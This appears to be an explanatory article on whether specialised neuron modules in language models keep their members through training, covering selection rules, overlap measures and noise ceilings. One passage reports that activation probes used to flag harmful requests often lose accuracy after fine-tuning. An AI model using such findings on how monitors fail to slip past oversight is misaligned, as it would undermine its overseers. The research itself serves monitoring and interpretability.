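# Do specialised neuron modules in language models persist through training?

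## What a specialised module is and what its persistence would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, called weights. Researchers who examine fully trained models find small groups of units that matter a great deal for some tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and very little for others, such as judging whether an object will float. Such a group is a specialised module. How these modules develop during training is much less clear. A module might form early and keep the same units for the rest of training, or its units might change while the model continues to do the task equally well. Most of the work that tries to distinguish these cases dates from 2025 and 2026.

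### Layers, heads, neurons and checkpoints

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, the result is the original token vectors plus everything that earlier layers have added (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream.

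A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between token positions. For example, to continue "The keys on the table" with "are", the model has to carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase, and attention heads do this. The MLP applies the same computation at every position separately. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the division this way.

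A neuron, in the sense used from here on, is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. For an input vector $x$, leaving out a constant term,

$$a_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

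where $r_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights through which neuron $i$ reads the stream, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $a_i$ is the activation and $w_i$ is the output vector. Many newer models have a more elaborate reading step, but the output is still a sum over neurons.

Pythia-410M, a small open model, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all. Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, has 88 layers of 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.5 million in all, and 96 attention heads in each layer.

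In each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, and all the weights move slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M on about 2.1 million tokens per step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and Li and Li kept one for every step of a short early stretch. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, had 35 checkpoints from the main training run of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, spread over two trillion tokens and at least 1,000 steps apart. Researchers can't see what a neuron did between two checkpoints, so the spacing limits what they can conclude.

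Training changes a neuron's weights but not its position in the network. Neuron 512 of layer 7 has the same layer and index at every checkpoint, so researchers can follow it through training. "The same neuron" therefore means the neuron at the same position, even though the inputs that activate it and what it adds to the residual stream can change completely.

### Specialised neurons in finished models

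Specialisation is a matter of degree. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so most concepts are spread across many neurons, a condition known as superposition (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). A module is therefore a set of neurons that contributes more to one task, or a few related ones, than to others.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for such modules. It tested six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks concerned language, twenty formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. These four domains come from neuroscience, which has found a distinct brain network for each. Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts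 with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table".

For each task, Han and colleagues estimated how much every neuron contributes to the model's preference for the correct answer, and kept the top 0.1%. The resulting list, or roster, has between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the size of the model. They measured the overlap between two rosters by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on at least one. The mean overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

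Two rosters of 1,311 neurons share about 300 neurons if they overlap by 12.9%, and about 76 if they overlap by 3.0%. Two random lists of that length would share one or two. So tasks from different domains still share many more neurons than chance would give, and two tasks from the same domain have rosters that mostly differ. Neurons for all four domains lie mainly in the same middle and late layers, so the four modules are not separate blocks of layers. Only the language neurons are also substantially present in the early layers.

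A shared roster does not prove that the model needs the neurons on it, so Han and colleagues intervened. They gave the model a prompt from one task, took the roster of another task, and replaced the activations of those neurons with the values they would have had on the alternative prompt. In effect this feeds evidence for the wrong answer through the chosen neurons alone. They counted a pair as correct only if the model favoured the right answer on both prompts, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Accuracy fell by a mean of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. (The model-by-model figures in the supplement average 23.5 and 2.7, which leaves the contrast intact.)

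The result varies by domain. Replacing language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on everything else by less than half a point. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The result also depends on the cut-off. Overlap within domains was more than four times the overlap across domains for lists of the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% against 10.2%). A study that follows large lists through training is therefore tracking much less specialised sets of neurons than the 0.1% lists.

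All of this describes trained models. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2-small, an old model with 124 million parameters that handles their language tasks well but fails the reasoning ones. The grouping there was weak and came almost entirely from language, and they conclude that modular organisation depends on being able to solve the tasks. Because this compares different models, it cannot show when the grouping appears during the training of any one model. They also suggest a reason for the grouping: if the same neurons handled unrelated computations, each update that improved one would tend to damage another. Their data do not test this, and they leave open how modules form. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), an earlier and smaller study, found task-specific clusters of neurons in the language model Mistral 7B and in a vision model. It also reported that patterns of neuron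 importance exist to some extent even in models with random weights, so some of what looks like a learned module may be present before training.

### Members, layers and dependence

Suppose a researcher finds a module at one checkpoint and examines the same model again 100,000 steps later. The module could have persisted in several senses. It may contain the same neurons. Its current neurons, whether or not they are the same ones, may lie in the same layers as before. Or disabling the original neurons may still reduce the model's performance on the task.

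A module can persist by one measure and not by another, as a hypothetical example shows. At an early checkpoint, a model's module for subject–verb agreement has ten neurons, six in layer 5 and four in layer 6. At a later checkpoint, the module has the same number of neurons in each layer, but only three of the original ten remain. The model gets 95% of the test sentences right both times. Most of the module's members have changed, but its distribution across layers has not. Disabling the ten original neurons in the later model lowers accuracy to 70%, while disabling ten random neurons has no effect. The task still depends on the original group because the three remaining neurons account for most of the module's effect. If those three had contributed little, accuracy would have stayed near 95% and the task would no longer have depended on the original group, even with the same membership and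 layers.

The steady 95% does not answer any of the three questions, because a model can keep its skill whether the way it performs the task changes almost completely or very little.

Some of these questions constrain one another. A neuron cannot leave its layer, so a module can migrate only by exchanging members in some layers for members in others. A module can also replace all its members with other neurons in the same layers, which changes its membership without migration. Membership and dependence are less closely connected, because a module's members are the neurons ranked above a cutoff. A neuron that slips from 1,300th to 1,320th place drops off a list of 1,311 although its contribution has barely changed, and a neuron that stays at the top may come to matter far more or far less to the model. Researchers therefore have to measure dependence separately. Wilam measured performance,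 dependence and membership separately for pieces of Python grammar, and the three followed different courses.

### Two uses of "lock-in"

Some papers describe the end point of this process as lock-in, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Li and Li use the term for a sharp rise in the number of neurons shared by the rosters of two related tasks. This overlap can grow while neurons keep entering and leaving both rosters, and Li and Li describe heavy turnover within their "locked" state.

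Lock-in can also mean that membership stops changing, so the same neurons serve the task from some step onwards. Wilam calls this settling and looked for the step at which it happens. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a similar "identity lock" in the units of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Each unit settles early into a pattern of activity, and later training refines the pattern without reassigning it. These units are not neurons in the sense used here, so applying the finding to rosters would require further evidence.

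From here on, lock-in means an end to membership change. A sudden rise in the neurons that two rosters share is an overlap jump.

### Explanations, edits and monitors

A statement such as "these 1,311 neurons serve subject–verb agreement" is about one checkpoint, but developers usually go on to train the model further, fine-tune it to follow instructions, or adapt it to a customer's data. Han and colleagues relied on some persistence when they chose instruction-tuned models, and cited earlier work reporting that the underlying circuits largely survive instruction tuning.

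What has to persist depends on how the module is used. A monitor that reads the activations of listed neurons works only as long as those neurons stay informative. An edit to the weights of listed neurons works only as long as the model keeps using them. A method that picks out a whole layer could still work even if all the specialised neurons in that layer were replaced by others in the same layer.

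Knowledge editing rewrites selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question, and later training can undo this local change. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measured how many edits still worked after further training on unrelated data. In the worst case, the success rate of a thousand edits made to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. Success sometimes rose instead, by 3.37 points with a different method on GPT2-XL. These experiments did not track rosters, so they do not show whether turnover caused the losses.

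There is more evidence on monitors, though it concerns probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations and flag, say, a harmful request. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and then updated the models. He defined a big drop as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Big drops occurred in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found losses of roughly 8 to 10 points on a third model, Qwen2.5-3B, after fine-tuning on refusals.

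Duan recovered most of the lost performance by training new probes on the updated models, so the information had mostly survived, but in a different place from where the old probe read it. Recovery was less complete in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Over a run of reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792. Some probes keep working on later checkpoints without refitting. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 200,000 of pre-training to predict the model's benchmark performance still had an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint.

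Duan's probes read the residual stream, to which thousands of neurons contribute, so they are only indirect evidence about which neurons belong to a module. A direction in the stream could stay the same while the neurons that write to it change. A direction may also be easier to update than a list of neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred directions for refusal, correctness and sentiment between different models by fitting a map between their residual streams on unlabelled prompts. Such a map does not update a list of neurons, so a researcher has to score the neurons again at the new checkpoint.

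## How a module's members are identified at each checkpoint

Neurons aren't labelled by task in a model's weights, so researchers choose a set of prompts, score every neuron with a formula, and keep the neurons that score above a cutoff. They repeat this at each checkpoint. The lists can differ between checkpoints because training has changed the model, but also because of the formula, cutoff or prompts, which can produce different lists even for an unchanged model.

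Studies of training use several formulas to identify a module's members. Two estimate how much a neuron affects the model's answer, a third measures how selectively the neuron responds, and a fourth measures how much it adds to the residual stream.

### Signed attribution patching

The direct way to test a neuron is activation patching, which Han and colleagues used on whole rosters. The model is run on "The keys on the table" ($x$) with one neuron set to the activation it has on "The key on the table" ($x'$), and the neuron's effect is how far the preference for "are" over "is" falls. This takes a lot of compute because every neuron needs its own run and Pythia-410M has 98,304 neurons.

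Attribution patching estimates all the results at once. Li and Li score neuron $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_{(x,x')} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $L$ is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". The gradient $\partial L/\partial a_i$ is the change in $L$ per unit of change in the neuron's activation, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. The product therefore approximates how far $L$ would fall if the neuron had its activation from the other prompt. Li and Li read the activations at the last token of the prompt, combine each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, and keep the 983 highest-scoring neurons (1% of the total), excluding any whose score is not positive.

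Three invented neurons show what the formula rewards.

| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Attribution | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 | +0.08 | 4.00 |

Neuron A is more active on the plural prompt, and its activity favours "are", so it scores well. Neuron B's activity also favours "are", but B is less active on the plural prompt, which reduces support for the right answer and makes its score negative. Neuron C is the most active of the three and has the steepest gradient, but it scores almost nothing because its activation hardly differs between the prompts. If the roster had one place, A would get it, whereas B would if Li and Li ranked neurons by the absolute value of the score.

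The estimate assumes that the effect of changing an activation is proportional to the size of the change. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that the estimate is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero at the measured activation, because the score is then small even if the activation matters a lot. They use a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the gradient over five points on the path between the two inputs.

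### Relevance patching and k50

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the same kind of agreement with sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", where the next word should be "is". They scored neurons by relevance patching:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[a_i(b)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right], \qquad m = \log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid b)}{p(\text{are}\mid b)}$$

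where $b$ is the base sentence. The gradient comes from a modified copy of the model in which each nonlinear step acts as a fixed multiplier during the backward pass, which makes the gradient less noisy. Yao and colleagues used the unpaired version of the method, which multiplies the gradient by the activation itself and not by the difference between two prompts. With the numbers in the table, and supposing the same gradients, neuron C would now come first. Li and Subramani used the paired version, so two studies that both report "relevance patching" may have scored neurons differently.

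Yao and colleagues use the scores only to list candidate neurons. They decide how many to keep by intervening on the model in two tests, both based on the agreement gap. $G^b$ is the average of $m$ over the base sentences. $G^s$ is the average when the model reads the partner sentences instead, such as "The keys to the cabinet", with $m$ still measuring how strongly the model favours "is" over "are". In a model that handles agreement correctly, $G^b$ is positive and $G^s$ is negative.

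A set of neurons $C$ is necessary to the extent that the gap disappears when their activations are fixed at their average values. It is sufficient to the extent that giving them their activations from the partner sentence moves the model towards the partner sentence's verb:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

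The cut, $k_{50}$, is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reaches at least 50% on both measures. Suppose $G^b$ is 3 and $G^s$ is −3. Averaging out the top 16 neurons reduces the gap to 1.2, so they are 60% necessary. Swapping in their activations from the partner sentence instead reduces it to 0.6, so they are only 40% sufficient, and 16 neurons are too few. If the top 32 reach 80% and 60%, $k_{50}$ lies between 16 and 32. Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated on a logarithmic scale, which here would give about 23, a list size they would not have tested.

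When the two gaps are equal and opposite, as here, 50% sufficiency means that the model has no preference between the verbs after the swap. That is a substantial effect, but other neurons may also contribute.

A roster cut at $k_{50}$ can shrink or grow between checkpoints, while Li and Li's has a fixed limit of 983 neurons. These changes in size affect any measure of turnover. If $k_{50}$ falls from 40 to 20, at least half the earlier members leave the roster, even if all 20 neurons on the new roster were on the old one in the same order.

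### Selectivity profiles

Wilam does not use gradients at all. His rule compares a neuron's response to a piece of Python grammar with its response to the same token used in some other way. For the `for` loop, one set of 720 prompts contains `for` in a working loop and another set of 720 contains it inside a string, a comment or a name. A third set, of ordinary code, supplies each neuron's usual mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$, separately for 20 combinations of token type and position in the prompt. The score is

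$$P_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in role}}[z_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out of role}}[z_i], \qquad z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

If a neuron's activation averages 1.1 at `for` in a loop and 0.5 at `for` in a comment, with the same usual mean for both and a spread of 0.3, its score is (1.1 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 2. Subtracting the comment average removes the response to the token alone. Dividing by the spread stops neurons with generally large activations from filling the list. Wilam keeps the top 5% of neurons, or 7,373 of the 147,456 in OpenCoder-1.5B.

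The score measures a neuron's response to loops, and a neuron can respond strongly without affecting the model's next token. Being on a roster based on this score is therefore weaker evidence that a neuron has a causal role than being on a $k_{50}$ roster.

### Routing-weighted magnitude

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In place of one large MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token and weights their outputs. A neuron in such a model is a hidden unit of one expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, score it on a body of text $D$ from one domain, such as mathematics or medicine:

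$$I_i^e(D) = \left(\sum_{t \in D} \big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\right)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the weight that the router gives expert $e$ on token $t$ (zero if the router does not select it), $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is its output vector. The score is the overall size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

This rule doesn't need a correct answer or a matched pair of prompts, so it works on any text. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish neurons that help with the text from neurons that hinder, and it will include a neuron with a large output on everything in every domain's module. The score also depends on how many tokens the router sends to each expert. If an expert receives four times as many tokens of the same kind, the scores of all its neurons double even though the neurons haven't changed.

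Zhou and colleagues then keep the top fraction of neurons within each layer, using four cutoffs from 1% to 12.5%. For a given cutoff, the number of members in each layer depends only on the layer's size, so the members' average layer cannot change between checkpoints. A study of whether modules migrate between layers has to rank neurons across the whole model, as Li and Li and Wilam do.

### How far the rules disagree

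Li and Li compared their signed rosters with rosters of the same size ranked by absolute value. The Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Han and colleagues used, was at most 0.284, or about 435 shared neurons out of 983. (They also list intersections of 483 to 596 neurons. If these refer to the same comparison, the index would be 0.33 to 0.44.)

The three-neuron example suggests that much of the difference comes from neurons like B, whose response works against the right answer. If both lists rank the same scores, any neuron with a positive score on the absolute-value list must also be on the signed list, so the other 548 or so would be neurons like B. Whether they belong to the module depends on how the module is defined, and a checkpoint study that counts them will follow a largely different group of neurons than one that leaves them out.

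The estimation method also affects which components are selected. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and paired relevance patching on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the same task, the two methods selected sets of neurons with a Jaccard index of only 0.16. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, changing the method altered the selection more than changing the task did. The index was 0.23 between the two methods on the same task and 0.56 between two different tasks under EAP-IG.

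On one of Li and Li's grammar tasks, how persistent the module appears depends on how its members are identified. The task tests agreement between a determiner and a noun with an adjective between them, as in "these red cars". Only 4.8% of the neurons on the attribution roster at step 165 already had positive attribution at step 1, a share Li and Li call "anchoring". They also built a "working set" from each neuron's estimated contribution to the task's prediction error, calculated as activation times the gradient of the error. That set looked stable, with a Jaccard index of 0.652 between one step and the next.

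The 4.8% and 0.652 figures cover very different spans of training, so they do not show that one set persisted and the other did not. An index of 0.652 between sets of equal size means that about 79% of the members stay from one step to the next, and a set that lost a random fifth of its members at every step would keep almost none of the original ones after 164 steps. Comparing the two sets at the same step is more informative. The overlap between the working set and the attribution roster rose from 0.18 to 0.40 during training, so the two rules mostly selected different neurons throughout. Li and Li leave open which rule defines the module.

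The rule can also affect when a module seems to appear. For the physical-reasoning tasks, Li and Li list modules as appearing at about step 19 with signed attribution, at about step 91 with one gradient-based ranking, and almost never with another. Wilam found that standardising activations can even reverse a trend. Over training, the size of the neurons' response rose for 144 of 169 Python grammar constructs when measured on standardised activations, but fell for 148 on raw activations. Both results can be correct, because a standardised response grows whenever the ordinary spread of a neuron's activations shrinks faster than its response does.

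The way scores are standardised can change which neurons are counted as a module's members with almost no effect on measured turnover. When Wilam standardised by token type alone, ignoring position in the prompt, the rule selected partly different neurons, but turnover changed by only 0.003 to 0.005.

### How far the prompts decide the result

A roster also depends on the wording and format of the prompts. In Li and Li's tests with synthetic prompts, swapping only the answer token replaced about 85% of a roster's members. They caution that the synthetic figures do not carry over quantitatively to their real tasks. They have designed a set of 22 tasks to measure the effect there but have not yet run it. When Zhou and colleagues compared text-generation and multiple-choice prompts with similar content, the rosters overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the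 same format.

Differences like these could mean that the model handles the two kinds of prompt by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The task is the same whatever the tokens are, so the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three independent samples of prompts for each. For every sample, they extracted a circuit from each of five fully trained Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits in all.

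The circuits are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so they are coarser than lists of neurons. The extraction method, ACDC, tests connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the model's output. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.366, but circuits from two samples of the same band scored only 0.385. Most of the apparent difference between circuits for common and rare tokens therefore also appears between samples of the same frequency.

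The circuits also had similar effects across bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Circuits from one sample of a band also performed about as well on the test prompts of another sample, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The researchers call this pattern phantom specialisation, in which small differences between prompts determine which of several interchangeable routes through a model the method keeps.

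The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted with rarer tokens reached 92.1% on common ones, while those extracted with common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. The pattern did not generalise to subject–verb agreement, where circuits again differed in structure but transferred broadly. To check that their procedure can detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed in six of these that the rules relied on different parts, and found that the extracted circuits differed in function as well as structure.

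For individual neurons, the effect of the prompt is larger still. Li and Subramani listed the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the units on at least half of the lists. When the units were heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of a prompt's list belonged to the task's circuit with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with relevance patching. When the units were neurons, the medians were 3.9% and 4.5%.

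Neuron circuits are more specific to their tasks than the coarser circuits of heads and blocks, so the coarser circuits should not be taken as the better description of a task. Li and Subramani switched off each circuit and compared the damage to its own task with the damage to the other five. Switching off a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points (EAP-IG) or 5.4 points (relevance patching) more than switching off another task's circuit. For neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. The exception was identifying the indirect object of a sentence, where switching off the task's neurons left accuracy unchanged.

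Neurons are thus the better unit for telling tasks apart, but which neurons score highest varies greatly from prompt to prompt. Li & Li and Yao et al. combine scores over many prompts before selecting neurons, which should give steadier lists than single prompts. Each list reflects an average over a particular mixture of prompts, so a different mixture can give different members.

### Comparing two checkpoints

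In Pythia-1.4B, two module extractions from the same finished model, using the same kind of tokens, had a Jaccard index of 0.385. An index of 0.38 between two checkpoints, found with the same procedure, would therefore be no evidence of change. To interpret an overlap between checkpoints, researchers first need the noise ceiling, which is the overlap between modules extracted from two independent draws of prompts at one checkpoint.

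That ceiling may change during training, so measuring it once may not be enough. Li and Subramani followed the small open model OLMo-2-1B through pre-training and found that reuse of units across prompts was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. As prompts share fewer important units, member lists from different samples of prompts are likely to overlap less, which could be mistaken for faster turnover in the module.

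Using identical prompts at every checkpoint removes the variation between prompt samples, but it makes the result depend on those prompts. It also requires the rest of the procedure to stay constant. In one of Li and Li's two runs, the measurements alternated between two "slots" on odd and even steps, which produced a two-step cycle in the overlap series. They identified the cycle as an artefact and left it in the data.

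Even a drop well below the noise ceiling shows only that the module's members have changed. To find out whether its mechanism has changed too, researchers still have to switch off the old members in the later model. The copying experiments also show the risk of defining a module's core too strictly. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions recovered 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy, whereas those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. Similarly, a researcher who counted only the neurons that were members at every checkpoint could miss most of a module that still works.

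Numbers are harder to compare across studies than across checkpoints. Li and Li selected the 983 neurons in Pythia with the largest estimated effect on an answer, while Wilam selected the 7,373 neurons in OpenCoder that respond most selectively to a piece of code. If one set's membership changes faster than the other's, the cause could be the selection rule, the cutoff, the task, the model or the stage of training. To separate these causes, someone would have to apply both rules to the same checkpoints of the same model.

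## How retention and turnover are measured, and where thresholds are set

With a roster for the same task at two checkpoints, a researcher can count the neurons that are on both. If $A$ is the earlier roster, $B$ is the later one and each has $k$ members, retention $R$ and turnover $T$ are

$$R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad T = 1 - R$$

Li and Li's rosters have 983 members. If 700 of them are still on the roster at a later step, retention is 71% and turnover is 29%. Whether 29% is a lot depends on how many steps lie between the checkpoints and on how much two rosters would differ if the model had not changed.

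### Converting between retention and the Jaccard index

The Jaccard index that Han and colleagues report has a different denominator, the number of neurons on at least one of the lists. Two lists of $k$ neurons that have a fraction $s$ in common contain $2k - sk$ different neurons between them, so

$$J = \frac{sk}{2k - sk} = \frac{s}{2 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

The conversion from shared fraction to Jaccard index works for comparing one task's rosters at two checkpoints or two tasks' rosters at the same checkpoint. At step 85 of one of Li and Li's runs, the rosters for two closely related grammar tasks share 53.6% of their members, which is a Jaccard index of about 0.37.

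| Fraction in common ($s$) | Jaccard index ($J$) |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.536 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.84 | 0.72 |

The formula assumes lists of equal length. Yao and colleagues' lists vary in length because they keep as many neurons as it takes to control half of the model's verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, their list has 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons on the step 18,000 list are also on the step 8,000 list, and 20 of them are on the step 50,000 list.

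Between steps 8,000 and 18,000, the roster lost half its members and gained none. Between steps 18,000 and 50,000, it kept 95% of its members, but more than half of the later roster was new. The Jaccard index is nearly the same for both intervals (0.50 and 0.48), although the roster shrank in the first and grew in the second. Dividing the number of shared members by the size of the smaller roster gives 100% and 95%. This ratio measures how much of the smaller roster is also in the larger one, and ignores the larger roster's other members.

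Yao and colleagues use a similar measure for their ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They count the neurons that appear on every roster after step 8,000 and divide by the size of the smallest of those rosters. The median result was 85%. The measure is strict because it excludes any neuron missing from even one roster, but dividing by the smallest roster raises the percentage.

### Chance overlap

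On average, two lists of $k$ neurons drawn at random from $N$ share a fraction $k/N$ of their neurons. Li and Li's rosters each contain 983 of 98,304 neurons (1%), so two random lists of that size would share about ten. Wilam's each contain 7,373 of 147,456 (5%), so two random lists would share about 369.

A tiny p-value against random lists is very weak evidence that a module persists, because real lists easily overlap more than chance predicts. Two random lists of 983 neurons would share about ten, give or take about three, so 20 shared neurons would already be unlikely to be a coincidence. Yet retention would be only 2%, and the module would have lost nearly all its members.

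Overlap also stays above chance even when a task's neurons have been replaced entirely, because different tasks use some of the same neurons. In Wilam's data, the rosters for two different Python constructs have a median of 13% of their neurons in common, against 5% by chance. He therefore uses the overlap between different constructs, not between random lists, as the lowest overlap that a changing roster could plausibly reach. Li and Li likewise reject the 1% figure as the zero point for overlap between tasks and use 4.2%, the average overlap at step 1 between their adjective task and its two close relatives.

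### The noise ceiling

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how much two rosters agree when only the prompts differ. For each construct, a program took eight basic patterns, or "cores", from a larger family and surrounded each with names, nesting and neighbouring code at the rates found in real Python files. The program then generated the whole set again, with the same cores in new surroundings. At a trained checkpoint of OpenCoder-1.5B, the rosters from the two sets shared a median of 84% of their members.

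The same architecture with random weights gave 28%, more than five times chance. The model had learned nothing, so the prompts and the architecture must produce some agreement on their own. The ceiling also has to come from a checkpoint close to the ones being compared, because 28% retention would be the highest the method could show in the untrained model but evidence of a large change in the trained one.

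The 84% is probably somewhat too high, because both sets of prompts use the same eight cores. When Wilam resampled the cores, the ceiling averaged 74% in the trained model and 21% in the untrained one. He has not compared two sets built on independent cores, which would be the stricter test.

Between the first two checkpoints in Wilam's record, 1,000 steps apart, the rosters kept 31% of their members, so turnover was 69%. Two sets of prompts at a single checkpoint already give a turnover of 16%, and subtracting this noise leaves 53 percentage points of change. (Wilam's own figure is 54, a median over constructs.) The other correction divides retention by its ceiling, the 84% retained between two sets of prompts at a single checkpoint. The result, 0.31/0.84, is about 37% of the overlap that the method could have shown. Wilam subtracts when he reports rates of change and divides when he looks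 for settling dates, and the two corrections should not be mixed.

Wilam shows the model the same prompts at every checkpoint, so an unchanged model would produce exactly the same roster. The 16 points described as noise are therefore a safety margin for neurons that are on the roster because of incidental features of the prompts, and whose departure would be weak evidence about the construct itself.

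Wilam also compares whole profiles, meaning the scores of all 147,456 neurons, so that no cutoff is involved. The distance between two profiles is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are proportional. He takes the distance between the profiles from the two sets of prompts as one unit. Neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differ by a median of 8.56 units at the start of the record and 3.56 units by 84 billion tokens. If that distance were below one unit, the method could not tell which of the two checkpoints a change belonged to. Because it is almost always above one, the spacing of the checkpoints limits the dating more than the prompts do.

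### The thresholds in use

Li and Li count a case of turnover when a roster keeps less than 50% of its members from one training step to the next. They use a separate threshold for migration, a shift of two layers. The two tasks in the 0.536 example, which they call the winner pair, are agreement between a determiner and a regular noun and agreement between a determiner and an irregular noun. Retention for these tasks did not fall below 50% in any of 117 cases.

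The researchers count only one case of turnover, in the adjective task at step 79, where retention was 49.6%. The module had 983 neurons, so retaining four more would have put it above the threshold. For the irregular-noun task at step 108, they report two retention figures, 49.3% and 57.0%, and attribute the difference to an unresolved question of definition. Whether a member of the winner pair crossed the threshold later in the run depends on which figure is used.

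Wilam's threshold is for the opposite event. He calls a construct settled once its retention, measured against a later checkpoint and divided by the noise ceiling, rises above 0.70 and stays there until training ends. That corresponds to an uncorrected retention of about 59% with a ceiling of 0.84, and about 52% with the ceiling of 0.747 that he gives for one late checkpoint. A construct can therefore count as settled even if it loses more than 40% of its members between two checkpoints.

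Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied how models track the part a word plays in an event. After "The courier delivered the package to the", the next word should be a destination such as "office". If the sentence has "with the" instead of "to the", the next word should be an instrument such as "truck". They ranked attention heads and whole MLP blocks by the attribution of the connections attached to them, and took the top 20 as the circuit. They called the circuit consolidated once the Jaccard index between checkpoints reached 0.6, which requires at least 15 of the 20 components to stay the same.

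This threshold is less strict than it looks, because the finished circuits have fewer than 40 active components. Two random lists of 20 from the same 40 would share ten on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.33. The threshold also doesn't measure turnover among individual neurons. An MLP block in Pythia-1B contains 8,192 neurons, and the block can stay in the top 20 even if the neurons that put it there change.

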